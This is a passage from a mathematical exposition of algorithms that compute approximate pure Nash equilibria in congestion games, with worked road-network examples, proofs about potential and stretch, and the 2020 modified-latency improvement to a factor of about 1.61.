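where ψ is a positive constant that the user of the algorithm chooses. Block i contains the players whose optimistic costs are above b_(i+1) and at most b_i. For ten players, linear latencies and ψ = 1, the factor is 40,000.

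The factor has to be large so that the total cost of the players in the next block is small compared with b_i. Even if all n players were in block i + 1 and each had a cost of n^d times their optimistic cost, their total cost would be at most n^(d+1) × b_(i+1), which is only b_i divided by 2^(d+1) × n^(2ψ). But the factor must also be polynomial in n, because otherwise the players with the lowest costs in a block could make exponentially many moves before the potential fell noticeably. In their summary of this work, *Computing Approximate Pure Nash Equilibria in Congestion Games*, Caragiannis, Fanelli and colleagues (2012) call it crucial that the costs of the players in each phase are polynomially related.

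Every player starts on their optimistic strategy. If players started from an arbitrary state instead, one with an optimistic cost of 1 might begin on a road that costs a million. If this player left the road in a late phase, its cost could fall a lot for someone who had settled much earlier and could no longer switch to it.

### What happens in a phase

In phase i, only the players in blocks i and i + 1 may move. Those in block i may make p-moves, and those in block i + 1 may make q-moves, where q is close to 1 and p is considerably larger. Every move is a best response, and eligible players can move in any order. Players in later blocks keep their optimistic strategies until they become eligible. The phase ends when no player in either block has a move of the required size, and the players in block i then keep their strategies permanently. The algorithm skips phases in which block i is empty,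 so there are at most n phases.

The lower threshold is

q = 1 + n^(−ψ).

The higher one depends on the stretch, which is the largest possible ratio between the potential at a q-approximate equilibrium and the lowest potential in the same game. If θ is an upper bound on the stretch for all games with latencies of degree d, then

p = 1 / (1/θ − n^(−ψ)).

This makes p slightly larger than θ. In large games with linear latencies, θ is close to 2. With a thousand players and ψ = 1, q is then 1.001 and p is about 2.008. A larger ψ brings q closer to 1 and p closer to the stretch, but it also widens the blocks, which allows more moves.

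### A run with three groups

A small road network with eight players shows the order of events. For illustration, the example uses thresholds of p = 2.5 and q = 1.1 and puts each group in its own block. These choices differ from the paper's, whose formula with ψ = 1 would put all eight players in a single block.

| Road | Latency with x users |
|---|---|
| A | 10,000x |
| B | 11,000 |
| C | 100x |
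| D | 140 |
| E | x |
| F | x + 1 |

| Players | Optimistic strategy | Alternative | Optimistic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| High: H1, H2, H3 | A and F | B and C | 10,002 |
| Medium: M1, M2 | C | D and E | 100 |
| Low: L1, L2, L3 | E | F | 1 |

All players start with their optimistic strategies. Because they share roads, each high player has a cost of 30,004, each medium player 200 and each low player 3. Two phases are enough because the low players settle in phase 2 and no group has lower costs.

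| Phase | High players | Medium players | Low players |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | p-moves | q-moves | wait on E |
| 2 | frozen | p-moves | q-moves |

The players make four moves in total.

| Phase | Move | Mover's cost | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | H1 switches to B and C | 30,004 to 11,300 | 2.66 |
| 1 | M1 switches to D and E | 300 to 144 | 2.08 |
| 1 | M2 switches to D and E | 200 to 145 | 1.38 |
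| 2 | L1 switches to F | 5 to 4 | 1.25 |

After H1's move, H2 and H3 each have a cost of 20,003. Once the medium players have left C, H2 or H3 could switch to B and C and reduce its cost to 11,200. That is a factor of 1.79, too small for a p-move, so they have to stay. M2's factor of 1.38 would also be too small for a p-move, but medium players need only a factor above 1.1 in phase 1. Both medium players now have a cost of 145, which would rise to 200 on C. Phase 1 ends, and the high players are frozen.

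When the medium players moved to E, they raised the low players' costs from 3 to 5. In phase 2, L1 moves to F. L2 and L3 then have a cost of 4 on E and would have a cost of 5 on F, so they stay. The medium players have no p-move, and the run ends. L1's move to F has raised the costs of the frozen players H2 and H3 from 20,003 to 20,004. They are still the players who could reduce their costs the most, and the factor is still about 1.79.

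### Why expensive players go first

Suppose the low players had settled first instead. They would have stayed on E, where their cost was 3, because F still had three high players on it and would have cost them 5. After the low players were frozen, the medium players would have joined E and H1 would have left F. Each low player would then have been stuck with a cost of 5, when moving to F would have lowered it to 4. More medium players on E would have widened the gap, as in the second section's example of twenty high-cost players joining a low-cost road.

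Sorting alone does not protect settled players, however, because two players on opposite sides of a block boundary can have almost the same cost. Suppose the boundary between two blocks is at 1,000, and a player X in the higher block is alone on a road with latency 1,010x. X could instead use a road that always costs 1,200. Twenty players in the lower block start together on a road with latency 990x, and each could use X's road instead.

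If these twenty had to wait until X was frozen, five of them would then make p-moves to X's road, with p still at 2.5. X's cost would be 6,060, about 5 times the 1,200 it could have had. The algorithm instead lets the twenty move during X's last phase, so X has a p-move and can leave as soon as two of them have joined its road.

This is the purpose of the q-moves. *Computing Approximate Equilibria in Weighted Congestion Games via Best-Responses* (2018), which adapts the algorithm to players of different weights, describes its corresponding small moves as "preparatory" for the next phase. No earlier phase prepares for block 1, but this does no harm because no players have been frozen before block 1's turn.

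### Why there are two thresholds

If all players used the low threshold q, a block that had settled could easily start moving again. At the start of phase i, no player in block i has a q-move, but some may be close to having one. A slight disturbance by the lower-cost players in block i + 1 could then give one of them a q-move. That player would shift a cost typical of block i to other roads, which could cause further moves in the same block and large changes for frozen players just above the boundary. With the higher threshold p, players in block i stay put unless the disturbance is large compared with their own costs.

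Still, one p-move might create another. Players who cannot save much by moving alone might save a lot if several of them move in turn. The stretch limits these savings. When block i has no q-moves, the potential in the subgame among any set of its players, with everyone else frozen, is at most θ times the lowest value they could reach. If p-moves shifted substantial costs, they would lower this potential by a factor of about p, which is impossible because p is larger than θ. Only p-moves that involve little cost can remain, or as *Improving approximate pure Nash equilibria in congestion games* puts it, "there is not much potential left to move".

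Using p for everyone would not work either, because players would then enter their last phase at a p-approximate equilibrium, and the relevant stretch would be larger. If a game has one player, who pays p on one road and could pay 1 on another, staying on the first road is a p-approximate equilibrium with p times the lowest possible potential. The stretch of p-approximate equilibria is therefore at least p, so a single threshold can never be larger than its own stretch. The algorithm needs a low threshold to prepare a block and a higher one for the block's final phase.

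### A coordinator and players who can find their best responses

The algorithm needs a coordinator who knows the players' optimistic costs, assigns the players to blocks and decides who may move. Players compute their own best responses, first for an empty network and later for the current loads, so the coordinator does not have to work out anyone's strategy. The bound on the number of moves therefore does not depend on the number of resources or strategies, although the total running time includes the time players take to compute their best responses.

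In a road network, a shortest-path computation is enough to find a player's best response, as Caragiannis, Fanelli and colleagues (2011) note in *Approximate Pure Nash Equilibria in Weighted Congestion Games*, but this step can be difficult in other games. *Computing approximate pure nash equilibria in shapley value weighted congestion games* studies games in which computing a single change of strategy is hard. Players in these games split the cost of each resource by the Shapley value, which averages the cost a user adds over all possible orders of arrival.

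Every move in the algorithm benefits the player who makes it, but selfish players would not follow the schedule on their own. H2 and H3 had to pass up a saving of 44%, and the low players had to wait through phase 1 even if they had an improving move. In Chien and Sinclair's symmetric games, players could move whenever their saving was large enough, as long as everyone got regular turns.

The same block order works in cut games, which are a game version of the weighted graph problem from the first section. Each player places one point in one of the two groups and tries to maximise the weight of its edges to the other group. Caragiannis, Fanelli and Gravin (2014), in *Short sequences of improvement moves lead to approximate equilibria in constraint satisfaction games*, add a preparatory phase for the first block. With this phase, polynomially many improving moves lead from any starting state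 to an approximate equilibrium with a factor slightly above 3.

Caragiannis and colleagues contrast this result with a cut game by Bhalgat, Chakraborty and Khanna. From some of its states, every sequence of ρ-moves to a ρ-approximate equilibrium is exponentially long if ρ is below 1.05. The two results concern different approximation factors, so the contrast does not prove that uncoordinated players would need exponentially many moves to reach a factor of 3. Uncoordinated players can quickly reach states that are good for the group, but Caragiannis and colleagues note that some player in such a state typically still has a strong incentive to move.

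## Why do players who have stopped moving stay nearly satisfied?

When the algorithm freezes a player, no switch would cut that player's cost by more than a factor of p. Players in later blocks keep moving, though, and they can raise the frozen player's cost or make one of its alternatives cheaper. Caragiannis and colleagues prove that all the later phases together hardly change the factor. At the end of play, no player can cut their cost by more than a factor of

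p × (1 + 4/n^ψ),

where n is the number of players and ψ is the constant that sets the width of the blocks. For linear latencies this is 2 plus at most a fixed multiple of 1/n^ψ. For polynomials of degree d it is d^(O(d)), which means d raised to a power that grows at most in proportion to d.

The proof defines a potential for just the players who move in a phase. If that potential is small, their moves cannot increase anyone else's cost by much, so most of the proof is about showing that it is small.

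### A potential for some of the players

Let F be a group of players who may move while everyone else is frozen. If t frozen players use resource e, then x players from F experience a latency of f_e(x + t) on it. The players in F are therefore playing a congestion game of their own, a subgame, and its potential is

Φ_F(S) = sum over all e of [f_e(t + 1) + f_e(t + 2) + … + f_e(t + x)],

where t and x are the numbers of frozen players and of players from F on e. When a player in F switches, Φ_F changes by exactly the change in that player's cost, just as Φ does.

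Φ_F is at least the sum of the latencies of all resources that F's players use, because the last term for each resource is the latency its users currently experience. Φ_F is at most the total latency of F's players, added up player by player, because no term for a resource is larger than the last one.

In the eight-player road network of the previous section, the three low players share road E with the two medium players at the end of phase 1, and the road's latency equals its load. With the others frozen, the low players' potential is 3 + 4 + 5 = 12. This lies between 5, the latency of the only road they use, and 15, their total cost.

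At the same moment, the high players' potential is 41,105 and the medium players' is 289. The three groups' potentials add up to 41,406, which is 6 more than the whole game's potential of 41,400. The difference comes from road E, where the calculation adds each group as if the other were already there. In general, the potential of a set of players is at most the sum of the potentials of its parts and at least the potential of any one part.

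### The stretch for linear latencies

To bound the stretch for linear latencies, Caragiannis and colleagues prove that if 1 ≤ q < 2, every q-approximate equilibrium S satisfies

Φ(S) ≤ [2q/(2 − q)] × Φ(S*),

where S* is a state with the lowest potential.

The proof starts from the fact that no player can gain much by switching alone to their strategy in S*. Write the latency of a resource as a·x + k, with a and k non-negative, and let x be its load in S and y its load in S*. A player who switches to their S* strategy finds at most x + 1 users on each resource there, and y players have that resource in their S* strategy. Each player's cost in S is at most q times the cost after such a switch. Adding this up over all players gives

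sum of (a·x² + k·x) ≤ q × sum of [a·y(x + 1) + k·y],

where both sums run over the resources and the left-hand side is the total cost in S.

The product xy mixes the two states, and the following inequality separates them:

xy ≤ x²/2 − x/2 + y².

The inequality holds for all whole numbers x and y from 0 upwards. If x = 1, it reduces to y ≤ y². Otherwise x²/2 − x/2 is at least x²/4, and x²/4 + y² − xy is the square of x/2 − y, which cannot be negative. The inequality can fail when x or y is a fraction, as with x = 1 and y = ½, so the proof relies on players being indivisible.

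Now 2Φ(S) is the sum of a·x² + a·x + 2k·x. This is the total cost in S plus the sum of a·x + k·x. Replacing the total cost by its bound, multiplying the remaining terms by q (which can only increase them) and then replacing xy gives

2Φ(S) ≤ q × sum of [a(x² + x)/2 + k·x] + q × sum of [a(y² + y) + k·y].

The first sum equals Φ(S), and the second is at most 2Φ(S*). Hence (2 − q)Φ(S) ≤ 2qΦ(S*), which is the stated bound. For q = 1.01, the factor 2q/(2 − q) is about 2.04.

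The same bound applies to every subgame, because t frozen players on a resource change its latency function from a·x + k to a·x + (a·t + k), where x now counts only the other players on it, and this function is still linear with non-negative coefficients.

Caragiannis and colleagues report that some games reach the limit of 2. A game with three players and six resources can do so when each resource's latency equals its load.

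| Player | Short strategy | Long strategy |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 and 4 | 2, 3 and 5 |
| Second | 2 and 5 | 1, 3 and 6 |
| Third | 3 and 6 | 1, 2 and 4 |

If all three players use their long strategies, resources 1, 2 and 3 have two users each and the others have one, so each player's cost is 2 + 2 + 1 = 5. A player who switched alone to the short strategy would also have a cost of 3 + 2 = 5. This is therefore an exact equilibrium, and its potential is 12. If all three use their short strategies, each player's cost is 2 and the potential is 6, the lowest possible.

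This game also shows what the high threshold p prevents. Suppose the first player switches even though it saves them nothing. The second player can then reduce their cost from 5 to 3, after which the third can reduce theirs from 6 to 2. Together, these moves halve the potential. If p is slightly above 2, the second player has to stay, because switching would reduce their cost by a factor of only 5/3, or about 1.67, and the chain of moves stops there.

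### Higher degrees

For degree d ≥ 2, Caragiannis and colleagues use a rougher argument that compares total costs. The total cost of a state is at least its potential and at most d + 1 times its potential, because 1^k + 2^k + … + y^k is at least y^(k+1)/(k + 1). The argument also uses the price of anarchy, the largest ratio between the total cost at an equilibrium and the lowest possible total cost. Christodoulou and colleagues bounded this ratio for approximate equilibria, and for 2-approximate equilibria it is at most d^(O(d)). Multiplying this bound by d + 1 shows that the stretch is also at most d^(O(d)).

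In their 2012 summary, Caragiannis and colleagues state the resulting approximation factor more precisely as d^(d+o(d)), where o(d) becomes negligible compared with d as d grows. *Improving approximate pure Nash equilibria in congestion games* lists factors just above 6, 20, 111 and 571 for degrees 2 to 5, based on a later, tighter analysis of the stretch by Feldotto and colleagues. These are all constants, but the larger ones are weak guarantees. In a 571-approximate equilibrium, a driver could spend nine and a half hours on a journey that would take one minute by another route.

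### Why the players who still move have little potential

Call the players who make at least one move during phase i the movers of that phase. Caragiannis and colleagues' key lemma limits the movers' potential at the start of every phase from the second onwards to at most

b_i/(2^d × n^ψ),

where b_i is the upper boundary of block i. With 100 players, linear latencies and ψ = 1, this is b_i/200. It is a strong restriction, since the costs of 100 players in block i could add up to 10,000 × b_i. Any mover's cost is at most the movers' potential, so a player in block i whose optimistic cost exceeds b_i/200 cannot be a mover in phase i at all. Such players have in effect settled one phase early, and this leaves a gap between the frozen players and those who still move.

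Suppose, for contradiction, that the movers' potential were larger. Some movers are in block i and make p-moves, and the rest are in block i + 1 and make q-moves.

The movers from block i + 1 start the phase on their optimistic strategies. As the previous section showed, their total cost there, whatever the other players do, is at most

s = n^(d+1) × b_(i+1).

Because of the width of the blocks, the limit in the lemma equals 2n^ψ × s. If the movers' potential exceeds this limit, nearly all of that potential must belong to the movers from block i. In that case, the potential X of these players alone at the start of the phase is more than (2n^ψ − 1)s.

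Let Y be the potential of all the movers at the end of the phase. The proof uses each mover's cost just after their last move to show that Y is little more than X/p.

- A mover from block i makes a p-move, which lowers the movers' potential by more than p − 1 times the player's new cost. The potential starts at X + s or less and ends at Y. The new costs of all these players therefore add up to at most (X + s − Y)/(p − 1).
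- A mover from block i + 1 makes a best response, so their new cost is no higher than that of the optimistic strategy. These costs add up to at most s.

The sum of all these costs is at least Y. Suppose the movers who use a given resource at the end of the phase are listed in the order of their last moves. When the third made that move, the first two had already made theirs and were using the resource, so the third's latency there was at least the latency for three movers plus the frozen players. The same holds for each position in the list, and adding up these latencies over all resources gives exactly the potential.

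In phase 1 of the eight-player example, the movers' costs after their last moves were 11,300, 144 and 145, which total 11,589. Their potential at the end of the phase was 11,389. It was 200 lower because H1's cost after its last move included 300 for road C, which two medium players later left.

Combining the bounds gives Y ≤ s + (X + s − Y)/(p − 1), and solving for Y gives

Y ≤ X/p + s.

The movers from block i have thus reached a state with much lower potential. But the movers from block i + 1 have also changed strategies, so this state is outside the subgame in which only the movers from block i may move. The proof therefore returns the movers from block i + 1 to their optimistic strategies, where their costs total at most s. The potential of the movers from block i is then at most X/p + 2s.

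At the start of the phase, these players had potential X and no q-moves, because phase i − 1 ends only when block i has none left. Since the stretch is θ, no combination of strategies could bring their potential below X/θ. But X/p + 2s is below X/θ, because p is larger than θ and s is tiny compared with X. This contradiction shows that the movers' potential cannot have exceeded the limit.

For 100 players with linear latencies and ψ = 1, the stretch is about 2.040 and p is about 2.083. Let b_(i+1) be 1, so that b_i is 400 million and the limit in the lemma is 2 million. If X were 2 million, the phase would bring it down to about 960,200. The players from block i + 1 would add at most 19,800, which is 99 players at a cost of 100 each, counted twice. The result would be about 980,000, but the stretch implies that it must be at least about 980,200, so X cannot be 2 million.

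### The constant in p

These numbers are close because the definition of p leaves almost no slack. The 2011 paper sets 1/p = 1/θ − 1/n^ψ, so 2s can be at most X/n^ψ. Its published proof omits the step of putting players back. With that step included, the estimates above bound 2s only by X/(n^ψ − ½), which is slightly too large. A more careful count gives the required bound when ψ is at least 1. At least one mover belongs to block i, so at most n − 1 belong to block i + 1, which lowers the bound on s by a fraction 1/n.

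Later papers include the step and subtract a larger margin. *Computing approximate pure Nash equilibria in weighted congestion games* (Caragiannis, Fanelli and colleagues, 2019) subtracts 2γ from 1/θ, where γ corresponds to 1/n^ψ. Subtracting 2/n^ψ in the present algorithm would make the proof work for every ψ. It would also raise the final guarantee for 100 players from about 2.17 to 2.21, but the limit for large n would still be 2. The figures in this section use the 2011 definition.

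The lemma also requires phase i − 1 to have run, but the published algorithm skips a phase if its own block is empty. Running phase i − 1 whenever block i − 1 or block i contains players fixes this.

### From small potential to small harm

Suppose player v is already frozen when phase i begins. The phase can raise v's cost only on resources that some mover uses when the phase ends. The rise is at most the sum of these resources' latencies, which is at most the movers' potential. The potential only falls during the phase, so v's cost rises by at most b_i/(2^d × n^ψ).

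Suppose a player v has stopped moving. The latency of v's alternative strategies can fall only on resources that some mover was using at the start of the phase. If v switched to such a resource, v might be an additional user and face a latency up to 2^d times what its current users face. The total latency of an alternative therefore falls by at most 2^d times the movers' potential. The key lemma's bound on that potential includes a factor that cancels the 2^d, so the fall is at most b_i/n^ψ.

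In phase 2 of the eight-player example, only L1 moved, and it ended with a cost of 4 on road F. The frozen players H2 and H3 also used F, so their costs could have risen by at most 4, but they rose by 1.

Let v belong to block t, and let δ be the sum of b_k/n^ψ over all phases k after phase t. During those phases, v's cost rises by at most δ in total, and the cost of any alternative falls by at most δ. By the inequality in the second section, v's final cost is at most (p + 1)δ more than p times the alternative's final cost.

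Each boundary is less than half the one before, so the boundaries from b_(t+1) onwards add up to at most 2b_(t+1). Every strategy costs v at least v's optimistic cost, which is above b_(t+1) because v belongs to block t. Thus δ is at most 2/n^ψ times the cost of the alternative, and v can cut their cost by a factor of at most

p + 2(p + 1)/n^ψ ≤ p × (1 + 4/n^ψ).

However the other players move, v's alternatives therefore cannot become so cheap that a disturbance of this size would count for much.

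The last few steps of the derivation make the bound looser than necessary. With 100 players, linear latencies and ψ = 1, each boundary is 400 million times lower than the one before, so the sum of the boundaries almost equals its first term. The factor is then about 2.11, instead of the 2.17 that the formula gives. Most of the excess over 2 comes from q and p, which the algorithm fixes in advance, and not from the effect of later players' moves on frozen players.

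### Counting the moves

The number of moves in a phase is at most the movers' potential at the start divided by the smallest amount a move can save. In phase 1, all players begin on their optimistic strategies, so the movers' potential is at most n^(d+1) × b_1. Everyone who moves has an optimistic cost above b_3. Even a q-move saves more than q − 1 = 1/n^ψ times the mover's new cost, and hence more than b_3/n^ψ. Since b_1/b_3 is the square of the ratio between neighbouring boundaries, phase 1 has at most

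2^(2d+2) × n^(5ψ+3d+3)

moves.

In later phases, the key lemma gives a much lower starting potential, and the same division yields at most 2^(d+2) × n^(4ψ+2d+2) moves per phase. With linear latencies, 100 players and ψ = 1, this bound is 8 × 10^16, compared with 1.6 × 10^23 for phase 1. Phase 1 therefore accounts for most of the bound on total moves, which is of order n^(5ψ+3d+3). Caragiannis and colleagues note that a weaker bound can be proved without the lemma, so the lemma is needed mainly to keep the frozen players nearly satisfied.

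*Improving approximate pure Nash equilibria in congestion games* gives a similar bound of order λΔ³n^(5c+5) for arbitrary non-decreasing latencies. Here c plays the role of ψ, λ is the stretch in that paper's version of the algorithm, and Δ is the largest ratio of a resource's latency with all n players to its latency with one. Δ is at most n^d for polynomial latencies but can be exponential in n for steeper ones, in which case the bound no longer guarantees a short sequence.

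For linear latencies, the formulas give the following values.

| Players | ψ | p | Guaranteed factor | Bound on moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 3.24 | 4.53 | 1.6 × 10^12 |
| 10 | 2 | 2.08 | 2.17 | 1.6 × 10^17 |
| 100 | 1 | 2.08 | 2.17 | 1.6 × 10^23 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 2.008 | 2.02 | 1.6 × 10^34 |

The guarantee exceeds 2 by roughly 16/n^ψ, so a small game needs a larger ψ to get close to 2. The bound on the number of moves grows with the fifth power of n^ψ, so halving the excess over 2 multiplies the bound by about 32.

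### What "polynomial" is worth here

A computer that carried out a billion moves per second would need about five million years for 1.6 × 10^23 moves. For small games, the polynomial bound is worse than the trivial bound, which is the number of states, since no state can repeat. A game in which each of n players has two strategies has 2^n states, and with ψ = 1 the polynomial bound is lower than this only from 72 players onwards. With ten players there are only 1,024 states, so it would be easier to check them all.

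The advantage appears as games grow, because doubling the number of players multiplies the polynomial bound by 2^11 = 2,048 but squares the number of states. The bound also does not depend on the size of the latencies, even if some players' costs are a trillion times higher than others'. By contrast, the simple count in the first section grew in proportion to the largest latency, and Chien and Sinclair's bound for symmetric games grew with its logarithm.

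This independence is also why the numbers are so large. The calculation for phase 1 assumes that the potential starts as high as players at the top of block 1 could make it, and that every move is the smallest a player at the bottom of block 2 could make. For 100 players, the costs at these two extremes differ by a factor of 1.6 × 10^17. If the optimistic costs of all 100 players lie within a factor of 10 of one another and fall in the first block, only p-moves occur. The potential then starts at no more than 10,000 times the highest optimistic cost, and each move saves more than 1.08 times the lowest, so play ends after at most about 92,000 moves.

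Skopalik and Vöcking's bad starting states are exponentially many moves away from every approximate equilibrium. The hardness results left open whether the state in which all players use their optimistic strategies could be one of them. Even with its large bound, Caragiannis and colleagues' theorem shows that it never is, for polynomial latencies of constant degree and the theorem's approximation factors. A path of polynomially many best responses always leads from this state to an approximate equilibrium, and Caragiannis and colleagues consider the existence of such short paths interesting in itself.

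## How close to an exact equilibrium can an efficient algorithm get?

With linear latencies, finding an exact equilibrium is PLS-complete, but the algorithm of the last two sections efficiently finds an approximate one with a factor slightly above 2. In 2011, Caragiannis and colleagues believed this was close to the best possible. They doubted that any polynomial-time algorithm could reach 1 + ε for every polynomially small ε. They also asked how the best achievable factor relates to the stretch, which is 2 for linear latencies.

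In 2020 one of them, Alexander Skopalik, worked with Vipin Ravindran Vijayalakshmi to lower the factor for linear latencies to 1.61 + ε, for any constant ε > 0. Their algorithm, in *Improving approximate pure Nash equilibria in congestion games*, is nearly the same as the earlier one, and they call the size of the improvement very surprising.

### Preparing players with modified latencies

In the 2011 algorithm, q-moves prepare a block for its last phase, whose threshold p must be slightly larger than the stretch. A smaller stretch would therefore allow a smaller p and a better final guarantee.

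The stretch depends on the states in which q-moves can end, which depend on the latencies players respond to. Skopalik and Vijayalakshmi therefore replace every latency function f with a modified function f′ for q-moves. The p-moves and the final guarantee still use the true latencies. If a resource's latency equals its load, the best modified latencies for the first four loads are as follows.

| Users | True latency | Modified latency |
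|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.611 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.222 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.056 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 |

For a single user, the modified latency is 61% higher than the true latency, while for four users the two are equal. Adding a second user doubles the true latency but raises the modified latency by only 38%.

This is enough to remove the bad equilibrium in the previous section's three-player game. In that equilibrium, all players use their long strategies, and switching to the short one would not change the first player's true cost. Under the modified latencies, the first player's long strategy costs 2.222 + 2.222 + 1.611 = 6.056 and the short one would cost 3.056 + 2.222 = 5.278, so the first player switches if q is below 1.14. The other two then switch as well, and the true potential falls from 12 to its minimum of 6.

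### The condition on the modified latencies

The modified latencies must guarantee a low stretch in every subgame, since the proof has to apply to whichever players happen to move in a phase. Consider a resource with t frozen users. Let x be the number of other players who use it in the current state, and y the number who would use it in some comparison state. Skopalik and Vijayalakshmi call a game strongly smooth with factor λ if every resource satisfies

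[f(t+1) + … + f(t+x)] + y·f′(t+x+1) ≤ λ·[f(t+1) + … + f(t+y)] + x·f′(t+x)

for all t, x and y from 0 upwards that the number of players allows.

The bracketed sums are the resource's contributions to the true potential of the subgame, in the current state on the left and in the comparison state on the right. The other two terms contain the modified costs f′. Adding x·f′(t+x) over all resources gives the players' total modified cost in the current state. If f′ never falls as the load rises, adding y·f′(t+x+1) over all resources gives at least the total modified cost they would have if each switched alone to their strategy in the comparison state.

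If the current state is an equilibrium under f′, no player gains by such a switch, so the first total is no larger than the second. Adding the condition over all resources then leaves

Φ_F(S) ≤ λ × Φ_F(S*),

where F is the set of players in the subgame, S the current state and S* the comparison state. The stretch is therefore at most λ. For a q-approximate equilibrium the bound is slightly larger, and it approaches λ as q approaches 1.

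### Finding the best modified latencies

For a given f, the condition is a list of linear inequalities in the unknowns f′(1), f′(2), … and λ. Finding the smallest λ is therefore a linear program, a type of problem that computers can solve in polynomial time. The number of inequalities is polynomial in the number of players, and each resource has its own program.

For f(x) = x, five of the inequalities are enough to determine the best λ.

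| t | x | y | Inequality | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | f′(1) ≤ λ | f′(1) ≤ λ |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 + f′(2) ≤ λ + f′(1) | f′(2) ≤ 2λ − 1 |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 + f′(3) ≤ λ + 2f′(2) | f′(3) ≤ 5λ − 5 |
| 0 | 3 | 2 | 6 + 2f′(4) ≤ 3λ + 3f′(3) | f′(4) ≤ 9λ − 10.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 ≤ f′(4) | f′(4) ≥ 4 |

The last two rows require 9λ − 10.5 to be at least 4, so λ is at least 29/18, or about 1.611. When λ = 29/18, the only first four values of f′ that satisfy the inequalities are those in the earlier table. Some choice of values for higher loads satisfies all the remaining inequalities.

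Without modification, f′(1) = 1 and f′(2) = 2, so the inequality in the second row becomes 3 ≤ λ + 1. This means λ must be at least 2, which is the old factor. The modified latencies allow a smaller λ by raising f′(1), but they cannot raise it above λ.

The last row comes from a subgame with three frozen users. If the condition had to hold only for the whole game, with t = 0, the requirement would be 10 ≤ 4f′(4), and f′(4) could be as low as 2.5. Guaranteeing the condition for every subgame therefore forces f′(4) to be larger, but the algorithm requires that guarantee.

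For polynomial latencies, it is enough to solve the program once for each power of x. This is because a road with latency 3x² + 2x is equivalent to two roads in a row with latencies 3x² and 2x, and multiplying f by a constant multiplies f′ by the same constant. For degrees up to 5, Skopalik and Vijayalakshmi show that a computer has to find only the first 150 values of f′. Beyond these, f′ can be f times a fixed constant, which is about 1.27 for linear latencies.

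### When a move raises the true potential

A q-move under the modified latencies can increase the mover's true cost. Suppose each road's latency equals its load, and a player who is alone on two roads could instead join two drivers on a third. Switching would raise the player's true cost from 2 to 3 but lower the modified cost from 3.22 to 3.06. If q is below 1.05, the algorithm makes the switch, and the true potential rises by 1.

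The true potential therefore no longer proves that a phase ends. While some players respond to f and others to f′, their moves might undo one another forever. To rule this out, Skopalik and Vijayalakshmi use the potential of f′, which adds up modified latencies in the same way as Φ adds up true ones. It falls at every q-move by definition. It also falls at every p-move, because the modified latencies stay close to the true ones:

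f(x) ≤ f′(x) ≤ λ·f(x) for every load x.

Both inequalities are special cases of strong smoothness. Setting x = 1 and y = 0 gives the lower bound, and setting x = 0 and y = 1 gives the upper one.

Suppose a p-move reduces a player's true cost from c to less than c/p. The player's modified cost was at least c before the move and is less than λc/p afterwards. Since the algorithm sets p to at least qλ, the modified cost falls by more than a factor of q. Every p-move under the true latencies is therefore also a q-move under the modified ones. Both kinds of move substantially lower the potential of f′, so the number of moves is polynomial by the same count as before.

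The same comparison applies to the players in the last block, who have made only q-moves. If they have no q-move under f′, they have no p-move under f.

The proof must also limit how much later moves affect settled players, because the true potential of the players who still move can now rise during a phase. Only players in the lower block can cause this rise, and each of them can always return to their optimistic strategy. Their modified cost there is at most λ times the true one, so their true costs also stay low after their q-moves. Because the blocks are wide, any rise is tiny compared with the costs of settled players. The final guarantee changes only from p(1 + 4/n^ψ) to p(1 + 5/n^c), where c plays the role of ψ.

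The new q-moves describe selfish behaviour less well than the moves in the 2011 algorithm, which always benefited the player who made them. Players would make q-moves voluntarily only if they also had to pay a toll of f′ − f on each resource while preparing. The new result therefore improves what a coordinator can compute, but it does not show that short sequences of truly improving moves lead to a factor of 1.61.

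### Better factors for higher degrees

Before 2020, the best factors for degrees above 1 came from a sharper analysis of the original algorithm. In *Bounding the Potential Function in Congestion Games and Approximate Pure Nash Equilibria*, Feldotto, Gairing and Skopalik (2014) showed that the potential of any state is at most a fixed multiple of the lowest potential, plus an extra term no larger than the sum of what the players could save by switching. The multiple depends only on the types of latency function in the game. At an exact equilibrium nobody can save anything by switching, so the extra term disappears and the multiple bounds the stretch.

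Modifying the latencies reduces the factors further, and the improvement grows with the degree. All factors in the table require an additional ε.

| Degree | Earlier factor | Factor with modified latencies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.61 |
| 2 | 6 | 3.35 |
| 3 | 20 | 8.60 |
| 4 | 111 | 27.46 |
| 5 | 571 | 98.14 |

For degree 5, the driver from the previous section who could make the journey in one minute might still spend 98 minutes on it.

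### Arbitrary latencies and the hardness results

Feldotto and colleagues also gave the first guarantees for general latency functions, and the 2020 algorithm works for all non-decreasing ones. Its running time and approximation factor both get worse as latencies become steeper, so it is consistent with Skopalik and Vöcking's theorem that finding a ρ-approximate equilibrium is PLS-complete for every constant ρ above 1.

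The previous section's bound on the number of moves grows with Δ, the largest ratio f(n)/f(1) of any resource. In the hard games with step functions, a resource costs nothing for one user and a lot for several, so Δ is not finite. In the other hard games, Δ can be exponentially large.

Strong smoothness also limits the approximation factor. Suppose that one more user multiplies a resource's latency by α when k players are already on it. With t = k − 1 and x = y = 1, the condition becomes

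f(k) + f′(k+1) ≤ λ·f(k) + f′(k).

Since f′(k+1) is at least α·f(k) and f′(k) is at most λ·f(k), λ is at least (α + 1)/2. In the exponential version of Scheder and Tantow's game for the four-clause formula with ρ = 2, every additional user multiplies the latency by 3⁴ = 81. The algorithm's factor for this game is therefore at least 41, far above the factor of 2 that the construction is designed for. The algorithm's factor grows exponentially with the number of clauses.

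One estimate in the published proof needs a correction for steep latencies. It bounds how far the latency of a settled player's alternative can fall, but leaves out the latency that this player would add by joining a resource. The 2011 proof included a factor of 2^d to account for this. In general the missing factor can be as large as Δ, and widening the blocks by another factor of Δ is enough to account for it. The bound on the number of moves then has a higher power of Δ but is still polynomial in Δ.

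### What is known between 1 and 1.61

No known hardness result covers linear latencies with non-negative coefficients for a fixed approximation factor between 1 and 1.61. The existing proofs need either negative offsets or polynomials whose degree grows with the game. Scheder and Tantow's bound on the degree is still about 3.5m for m clauses when the approximation factor ρ is very close to 1, so their construction does not achieve a constant degree even when the equilibrium must be nearly exact.

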